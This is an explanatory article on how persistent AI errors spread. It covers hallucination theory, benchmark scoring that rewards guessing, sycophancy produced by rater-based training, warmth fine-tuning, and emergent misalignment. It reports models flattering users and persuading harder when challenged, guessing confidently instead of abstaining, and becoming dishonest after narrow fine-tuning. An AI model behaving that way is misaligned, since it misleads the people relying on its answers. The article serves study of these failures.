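# How persistent errors in AI outputs affect the information environment over time

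## What a persistent error is, and how AI answers reach people

A persistent error in an AI system is a mistake that recurs in the same direction when people ask the same or a similar question again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about health, law, history and the news for more than a billion people, and search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links. Many of the mistakes in these answers are intermittent, but those that return every time, for everyone who asks, could affect the information environment, meaning all the sources, answers and conversations from which people form beliefs about the world. The size of this effect, and whether it fades or grows over the years, depends first on the kind of error.

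### Errors, error rates and their units

An error is a statement that contradicts the best available evidence. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, defines all misinformation in much the same way. By this definition, a true answer can become an error without any change in wording. For example, a chatbot that names last year's prime minister as the current one may be repeating something that was correct when its training ended.

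An error rate is the share of some unit, such as claims or answers, that a judge marks as wrong, and the choice of unit can change the rate greatly. If an answer contains ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 10% when the judge counts claims and 100% when the judge counts whole answers. The rate also depends on whether the total includes abstentions, where the system declines to answer or says that the answer is not known. If a system gets 100 questions, declines 20 and answers 8 of the other 80 wrongly, it has answered 8% of the questions wrongly, but 10% of its answers are wrong. Audits of chatbots use different units, so a percentage means little unless the unit is stated.

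The same question can produce different answers each time it is asked. A language model, the program inside a chatbot, computes a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable words. Random error, which statisticians call variance, differs from one answer to the next and cancels out in an average. Systematic error, or bias (in the statistical sense, not prejudice), remains after averaging many answers to the same question. When a model gives one wrong answer nearly all the probability, almost all of the error is systematic, and users encounter a persistent error.

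### Two systems that are both wrong 10% of the time

Suppose there are two systems, R and P, and a long list of factual questions. R errs at random. Each time it is asked a question, it independently has a 10% chance of answering wrongly. P errs on a fixed tenth of the questions, repeating the same wrong answer whenever it is asked a given one, and always gets the rest right. An auditor who asks each system every question once will find an error rate of about 10% for both.

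If a careful user asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, a wrong answer from R can win only if at least two tries fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.001, so a wrong answer wins at most 2.8% of the time. The rate may be lower because two failed tries may give different wrong answers, in which case no wrong answer has a majority and the user can see that something is wrong. Five tries reduce the maximum to about 0.9%. P gets the same tenth of the questions wrong however many times the user asks, and three matching answers may make the user more confident than before.

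Real systems presumably fall in between. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of questions and another 5% of its answers are wrong at random, spread over the remaining questions. Three tries cut the error rate from 10% to about 5.8%, and no number of tries will get it below 5%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure the mixture. They hold a model fixed, usually draw at least 30 answers to each question, and split the error into two terms:

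ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

The share of variance in the total is what they call error-incoherence. It runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the sums for R and P are short. R averages 0.9 on each question, so its bias is 0.1, its squared bias 0.01 and its variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.10, and variance makes up nine tenths of it. On the questions that P fails, the bias is 1 and the variance 0, which averages out over the whole list to an error of 0.10 with no variance at all. (Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the split that works on probabilities, and they report that other versions give similar results.)

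Errors like P's occur in real models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each wrong answer a model gave, drew 15 more answers to the same question, and labelled the error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models, the largest more than fifty times the size of the smallest, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held level or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that on easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the levels may well have changed. If the pattern has held, the remaining errors on simple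 factual questions tend to be persistent.

Equal error rates can therefore have unequal effects, on groups of users as well as individuals. Two people who ask R the same question get one right and one wrong answer in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the disagreement may lead one of them to check. Two people who ask P the same question always get the same answer, so they never have a disagreement to prompt a check. Software that looks for disagreement has the same problem. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that flags a question if repeated answers diverge, and on self-consistent errors it did about as badly as guessing, and sometimes worse.

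P does have the advantage that its errors are repeatable. Anyone who finds one can show it to the developer, who can reproduce it and try to fix it, so a persistent error does the most harm before anyone notices it. A mistake by R has probably disappeared by the time someone goes back to look.

Neither R nor P drifts. Drift is a lasting change in an error rate, as distinct from day-to-day variation. If an update left P failing on an eighth of the questions from then on, P would have drifted. The errors themselves can also change while the rate stays the same. P might fail on one tenth of the questions before an update and on a completely different tenth after it, and an auditor who looked only at the rate would report no change.

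### Hallucination, sycophancy, misalignment and disinformation

An error is persistent if it recurs when people repeat the question. Other common terms classify errors by what the statement looks like, how it came about or what someone meant by it, and several can apply to the same error.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model makes but that is false or has no support in the model's sources, such as a description of a court case that never took place, with a date and a judge. The model may make the error once or every time someone asks the same question.

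Sycophancy is agreeing with or pleasing the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. For example, a chatbot may give in when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Such errors can persist yet be hard to measure, because their direction depends on who is asking. Two users with opposite opinions may each get their own opinion back every time, and an average over both would show little systematic error. Pushing back doesn't reliably expose a mistake either. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery.

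Misalignment is a gap between what training has led a system to pursue and what its developers or users want from it, which here is accurate information. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" and that their makers optimise for goals such as speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Much of the safety literature uses the word for an AI that pursues an unintended goal with superhuman competence, and Hägele and colleagues treat consistent failure as the mark of misalignment. But a model can be consistently wrong without having a wrong objective. A model whose training rewarded only accuracy would still repeat a false date if every document it learned from contained that date.

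Disinformation is intentional falsehood. A person who has a chatbot write a fake news story produces disinformation with a new tool. There are also mixed cases, in which someone plants a false page on the web and a chatbot, which has no intentions, repeats the lie to readers.

Shao argues that falsehoods a machine produces without intent to deceive belong in a category of their own. Research on human misinformation traces it to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, predicting likely words from patterns in its training data, without beliefs or communicative goals. Fact-checking and other usual remedies often presuppose a communicator with intentions. A hallucination may have no identifiable author to confront and no agenda to expose, and Shao suggests that this may make people less likely to challenge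 it directly.

Shao's stronger reason for distinguishing AI errors from human ones is that the machine has no beliefs. Its lack of intent to deceive is not enough by itself, because people also spread falsehoods in good faith, for example when they misremember a date. An honest but mistaken person holds a view, can say where it came from and can change it when shown evidence, after which they will probably stop repeating the mistake. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation generally does not change the answer the next user gets. The distinction is useful mainly for working out where errors will appear and what would remove them, since a reader who acts on the false date is no better off whether it came from a person or a chatbot. Shao calls the framework provisional and says that the persuasive power of hallucinations still needs testing.

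### Where errors enter during a model's life

Shao compares the safeguards against hallucination to slices of Swiss cheese. Training data, the training process and the checks on finished output each have holes, and a false statement reaches the public when the holes line up.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word of that text well. Mistakes and gaps in the text can pass into the model at this stage.

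Post-training is all the training after that first pass. People rate the model's answers, or programs check them automatically, and further training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If confident guesses score better than admissions of ignorance, the training favours guessing. Shao also notes that adjustments aimed at one domain often cause unintended distortions in others.

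The developer releases the model through an app or a website, with standing instructions and filters. After release, the parameters and the errors in them usually stay the same, although the developer can change the instructions at any time. Filters catch some bad output but have trouble catching subtle errors such as fake citations.

Many products also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, usually from the web, and the model reads them before it answers. This can correct outdated or missing knowledge, and Axios reports that it has begun to improve accuracy, though not to 100%. Retrieval can also introduce new errors. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. An error of this sort may last until the page is taken down.

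Finally, the developer replaces the model, sometimes very soon after releasing it. OpenAI presented an update of its GPT Sol model at its developer conference in September 2026, one week after the previous version, according to the Czech news report *20 novinek od OpenAI* (Hospodářské noviny, 2026). The new model may have the same errors as the old one, lack them or have new ones, and outsiders can find out only by asking the old questions again.

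### How many people receive these answers

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave the same figure for ChatGPT on stage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). This is the company's own count, and it is a third higher than the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. With that many users, even an obscure question is asked by many people. If one user in ten thousand asks it in a given week, 120,000 people get an answer. With a system like R, about 12,000 of them get a wrong answer. With a system like P, either none of them do or all 120,000 get the same wrong answer.

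For what people do with these tools, the best recent evidence is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The polling firm YouGov questioned 18,921 people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States between August 14 and September 28, as ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) sets out. Only six of the nine countries (all but Australia, Finland and Norway) took part in earlier years, so the trends rest on those six. There, the share of people who use generative AI at least once a week rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, gives further averages as one of the report's three authors, and ECO adds those for daily use:

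| Share of respondents, six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used it to get information in the last week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it for news in the last week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Getting information is now the most common use. It includes researching a topic (24% of respondents), asking for advice (20%) and asking factual questions (18%), which is the use closest to the example of R and P. News remains a minor use, at 8% across the nine countries and 12% in the United States. In the institute's separate *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers 45 markets, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026).

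Across the nine countries, 57% of respondents said they had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in search results during the previous week, while about half had deliberately used a generative AI system. A persistent error in such a summary therefore also reaches people who never chose to consult an AI.

These averages hide wide differences between countries, from 42% weekly use in the United Kingdom to 68% in Argentina. C5N's *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) cautions that an online survey mostly reaches people who are already online, which probably raises the figures. People's failure to recognise AI lowers them. In a survey that Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it, so some respondents who reported no AI answers in their search results may have read one without noticing.

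## Errors that come from the training text and from how answers are scored

Some errors start in the text a model learns from, and some survive because developers' tests reward a confident guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that later training leaves many of them in place because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both claims and adds an experiment.

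"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) opens with an example about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its co-authors. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why a model trained on true statements makes false ones

The argument is about base models, which are models at the end of pretraining. A base model assigns some probability to every plausible statement. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. They compare writing statements with the easier task of labeling statements as valid or false. Half of the statements to label come from the training text, and half are random plausible falsehoods.

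Any language model can serve as a sorter. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is then:

ERROR RATE ≥ 2 × SORTING ERROR − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the sorting error is the share of statements the sorter mislabels. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

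To prove the bound, suppose the sorter wrongly accepts a share *a* of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a share *a* of what the model writes. Suppose the sorter also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share *r* of the training text. A calibrated model gives all the rejected statements, valid and false, a total probability of about *r*. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E together, so the rest must fall on falsehoods. The total probability of the model's false statements is therefore at least *a* + *r*, minus the two corrections. Valid and false statements each make up half of the sorting task, so the sorting error is (*a* + *r*)/2, and doubling it gives the bound.

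Both corrections are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. Pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

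The error rate then depends mainly on how hard it is to sort correct statements from incorrect ones. Misspellings are easy to spot, and models rarely misspell. If the training text never mentions a person, no sorter can do better than a coin toss on that person's birthday, so the sorting error is 1/2 and nearly every date the model offers will be wrong.

Correct statements can also be hard to sort from incorrect ones because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as fragments (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and counts one D. If the two models had similar training text, a better model fixed this error without any more facts.

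### The singleton rate

A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

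The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements collected so far are about people who appear only once, then about a fifth of the next statements from the same source will be about people who haven't appeared at all. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, but it gives a date anyway because the text it learned from usually does.

The singleton rate is the share of statements that are about people mentioned only once. If a training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 about people mentioned once and 800 about 100 people mentioned eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the people are singletons. The predicted error rate likewise applies when users ask about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about their own relatives would get far more wrong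 answers.

The "about 20%" figure also omits an allowance for chance, which lowers the guaranteed minimum. With N training examples, the allowance is 2/364 for birthdays plus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. This is about 2 percentage points for 100 million examples, leaving a minimum of 18%, and about 12 points for a million examples, leaving 8%.

These figures rest on several assumptions. The first two are that the facts have no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, and that each fact is always written the same way. Questions are also assumed to follow the same distribution as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Finally, the training text is assumed to contain no errors, and dropping that assumption generally makes matters worse.

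The bound assumes calibration, and a model that abstains need not be calibrated. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. It avoids errors by not matching the frequencies of ordinary text. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent them, because the bound already allows for text that contains abstentions. A base model presumably learns how often writers abstain, which has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

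With retrieval, the assumption that the model has only its training text no longer holds. If a search finds the one obituary that gives the date, the singleton rate no longer limits the answer. If it finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain, and how developers score answers affects which it does.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being right. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is, as long as it is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit but might still rank an abstention below an answer that contains a hallucination.

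On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would have picked o4-mini, the model that misleads more users. Developers also use such scores to choose training data and methods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a case where a test affects training even more directly, because the test is also used as training material and every response without the matching number earns zero.

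The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × L

This is positive only if *p* is above L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set the average to zero at *p* = *t*, which gives L = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At exactly 75% confidence, three right answers earn 3 points and one wrong answer loses them again. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.)

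| Confidence threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

How well the rule works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a false date will give that date at every threshold in the table, so a penalty mostly removes errors made with lower confidence.

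Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. In the Nature version of their paper, they tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so it would have lowered a model's leaderboard score. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by abstaining every time. However, like any check for disagreement, the safeguard misses persistent errors.

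### Objections, and whether tests have changed

Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows which scoring favours a cautious system, but it does not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring. The claim that leaderboards make hallucinations persist therefore still rests on a plausible argument about incentives, which leaves open how much of the problem new scoring would remove.

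Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers may not change its behaviour enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their decisions to answer, and found that the models kept answering wrongly even when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. Building the incentive into training has its own risks. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some formulas for rewarding well-judged confidence let a model score higher by answering wrongly. Several models did this mostly by abstaining, which the graders counted as a wrong answer, and accuracy generally fell. No single penalty is correct for every error, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

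Some tests now penalise wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, a November 2025 test with 6,000 questions in six fields. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces its instructions, which tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. In the first results, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that models with strong general ability did not reliably have few hallucinations. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.8, to commercial retrieval products without telling them the rule. This is closer to what their users encounter. Researchers also use such penalties in training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one earlier method with a penalty of 1 and another that trains a separate model for each penalty.

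Older tests have been slower to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, examined four of them and found that none rewarded abstention. It also cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions. If the error is in the answer key, a model can lose a point for a correct answer.

### Facts that the text rarely mentions

Birthdays are an extreme case because they follow no pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the much wider class of facts that appear rarely in training text. This class includes facts in languages with little text online, the customs and history of less documented regions, specialist knowledge, and events that are very recent or that people stopped discussing long ago. In one study it cites, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even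 when the prompt contained the relevant signs.

In pretraining, each mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so a fact's influence is roughly proportional to how often it appears. Updates from more common material can then overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact. Rare names also tend to reach the model in many small fragments, which are harder to learn as a unit. Even a learned fact may not appear in the output, because many systems discard the least probable words before choosing one, and the right name may be among them.

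The link between accuracy and frequency in the training text has held across several generations of models. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and found correlational and causal evidence that accuracy depends on that count. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate as subjects became more obscure. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies by Llama 3.1 70B were still markedly less precise for little-known people than for famous ones.

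Badhe and colleagues also report a "log-linear law", by which errors rise as a fact's popularity falls while the model's confidence does not fall in proportion. The original result is narrower. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied pairs of competing facts, and their measure of popularity is the ratio P between mentions of the commoner fact and mentions of the rarer one. They found:

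R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants they fitted to the data. R is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the question it correctly answers. Because of the logarithm, going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. A rare fact with no strong competitor may therefore be less prone to this error than a more familiar fact with a famous competitor. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un.

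Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial data and fine-tuned existing models on invented facts to control the ratio exactly. R also rose with model size. This is compatible with the 2022 study's finding that larger models learn rare facts better, because a larger model can learn more rare facts and still output a dominant competing fact instead. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the formula cannot be assumed to predict how today's largest systems behave.

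Errors on rare facts can be scattered or persistent. DeepSeek-V3 did not lean towards any particular wrong birthday and gave three different ones. When a more common fact overshadows a rare one, it pulls the model towards one specific wrong answer, so the error is more likely to be persistent.

### Falsehoods that the text repeats

The discussion so far has covered only training text that is true, but real text contains mistakes, and a model that copies its sources well also copies the mistakes they share. Lin, Hilton and Evans built the test TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how far models mimic human falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite it among the evidence that models replicate errors from their training data. They add that post-training has since reduced some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

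Suppose 70% of the sentences on some question repeat a misconception and 30% correct it. A perfectly calibrated base model will give the false answer 70% of the time. If the system always picks the most probable answer, it will give the false one every time.

More training text could correct a model's error about the birthday of a minor official who appears in only one obituary, provided that some of the new text mentions the official again. It would also introduce other people who appear only once, so it would not necessarily reduce the overall error rate on birthdays by much. For the false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, doubling the text without changing the share of false sentences would leave the model just as wrong, and perhaps more confident.

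Different training data could correct the false belief about the Great Wall, for example if the developer gave more weight to reliable sources. Post-training can also help, because the correction is already in the text. For a birthday the model never saw, post-training can only teach it to abstain. A penalty for wrong answers would encourage a calibrated model to abstain on the birthday, because it is unsure of the date, but would do little about the Great Wall if the model is confident. Retrieval can settle the birthday if the obituary is online. For the Great Wall, the answer depends on which pages the search returns, since some may repeat the myth.

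## Errors that later training adds or removes

Post-training changes how often a model gives each possible answer. If a base model repeats a misconception 70% of the time, it may repeat it almost never or almost always after post-training, depending on what the training rewarded.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was an early source for the finding that post-training worsens calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the general pattern that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning (training on example requests with good replies) and learning from human ratings make calibration worse, even when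 accuracy improves.

Pretraining keeps a base model roughly calibrated, but rewarding good answers doesn't create the same pressure toward calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that a base model should be calibrated over the meanings of its answers, not just the words, if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will vary. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on ratings or rewards, though it doesn't rule it out. It also predicts that calibration can break when a model reasons in writing before answering, presumably because the model can no longer predict from the question alone where its reasoning will lead.

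*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration on mathematics problems in models of several families and sizes. The score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated by grouping answers by confidence and giving larger groups more weight. A model that was always 90% confident and right 60% of the time would score 0.3. Before further training, every model scored above 0.3, mostly because of overconfidence, and training with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. The poor starting scores may reflect the task, since mathematics problems usually call for written reasoning and the older finding concerned multiple-choice questions.

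Post-training can also make errors depend on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, was more sensitive to how a question was phrased than the base version. A chat model may therefore give one user the same wrong answer every time but give the right answer to someone who words the question differently, so rephrasing a question may expose an error that repeating it would not.

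### How human ratings produce sycophancy

To train a model on human approval, developers show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, usually according to this rule:

CHANCE THAT RATERS PREFER A TO B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a user states a false belief. Answer A agrees with it and answer B corrects it, and raters prefer A 60% of the time, perhaps because they don't know the facts and A is more pleasant to read. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

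Next, the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. They usually add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving far from the model's original probabilities. The probabilities that best balance the two aims are:

NEW PROBABILITY ∝ OLD PROBABILITY × e^(score / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally agreed with the user half the time would now agree 98% of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes a nearly fixed habit in the model. This figure only illustrates the mechanism, because real training usually stops short of this ideal balance and reward models are imperfect.

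The same arithmetic applies to the misconception that the base model repeated 70% of the time. If raters prefer the true answer 60% of the time, the model's rate of giving the false one falls to about 4%. If they prefer the false answer 60% of the time, that rate rises to about 99%. In both cases the answers vary less than before, so any error that remains is more likely to be persistent.

Sharma and colleagues gave the first full account of sycophancy in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites their work for the finding that learning from human ratings can increase sycophancy, so that models adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains the chatbot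 to be overconfident. This adds to the effect of test scores that reward guessing.

Training models on raters' approval improves accuracy when raters can recognise the right answer and prefer it. Dan Klein's claim to Axios that training for anything other than truth will erode the truth is therefore too broad. The risk to accuracy is greatest where raters can't check the answer, as with rare facts and specialist advice. Developers can also reduce sycophancy once they measure it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated markedly less.

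### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train chatbots to be friendly, which can affect accuracy even when nobody rewards false statements. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They produced warmer versions of existing replies, following instructions to express empathy, use caring language, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend. The instructions also required each new version to preserve every factual detail, add little length, and leave code, equations and quotations unchanged.

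Models trained to be warmer in this way became less reliable and more sycophantic. If the rewriting followed the instructions, the new replies were as accurate as the old ones, so the models did not learn the errors by copying false statements. More likely, training a model to write warmly also makes it avoid contradicting users, because people who write warmly tend to avoid contradiction and the model learned both habits from human text. The instruction to validate feelings may have contributed, since a user who is sad about something untrue can easily take sympathy as confirmation.

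A comparison of two released models provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit with about 4,100 investigations of each model across about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 was less warm and less sycophantic than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The drop in warmth may not have caused the drop in sycophancy, because much else changed between the two models and the audit's definition of warmth includes a positive attitude while disagreeing with the user.

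### Flawed training on one subject and answers on others

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on narrow flawed data, such as insecure code, can lead it to behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Many companies fine-tune models for their own purposes, so a flaw in their data could alter answers that nobody thought to test.

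*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure, the honesty rate fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the fine-tuned model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had extracted from the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty rate to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of the relevant knowledge, and the training had mainly changed whether its answers reflected it. The same two versions reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. These figures don't measure how often the model gets ordinary factual questions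 wrong.

Attempts to replicate emergent misalignment have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open-weight models and found consistent misalignment across repeated runs in only two, mostly at the largest sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites other work that found the effect across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changed very little of the model. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement. The latter paper, also citing earlier work, notes that the misalignment rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when the threshold for calling an answer misaligned changes. A single rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

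*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the training replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could push models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. Misalignment also varies between test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. Developers might use such predictions to choose what to test.

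Repairs can make the remaining errors harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work on three remedies that developers use in production. They reduced misaligned behaviour but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, including after benign prompts. An audit that did not test those contexts would miss it.

### Right, wrong and declined answers in newer models

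A newer model does not always make fewer errors than the one it replaces. According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the share of wrong claims was 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The share of answers with at least one major error also rose and then fell, from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8%.

A change in the number of wrong answers can come from knowing more or from declining more often, and the test AA-Omniscience separates the two. Its makers, the firm Artificial Analysis, publish three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

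HALLUCINATION RATE = WRONG / (WRONG + PARTLY RIGHT + DECLINED)

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that its hallucination rate was 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If both figures describe the same setting, the model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. Since it answered 57% correctly, about 39% of its complete answers were wrong.

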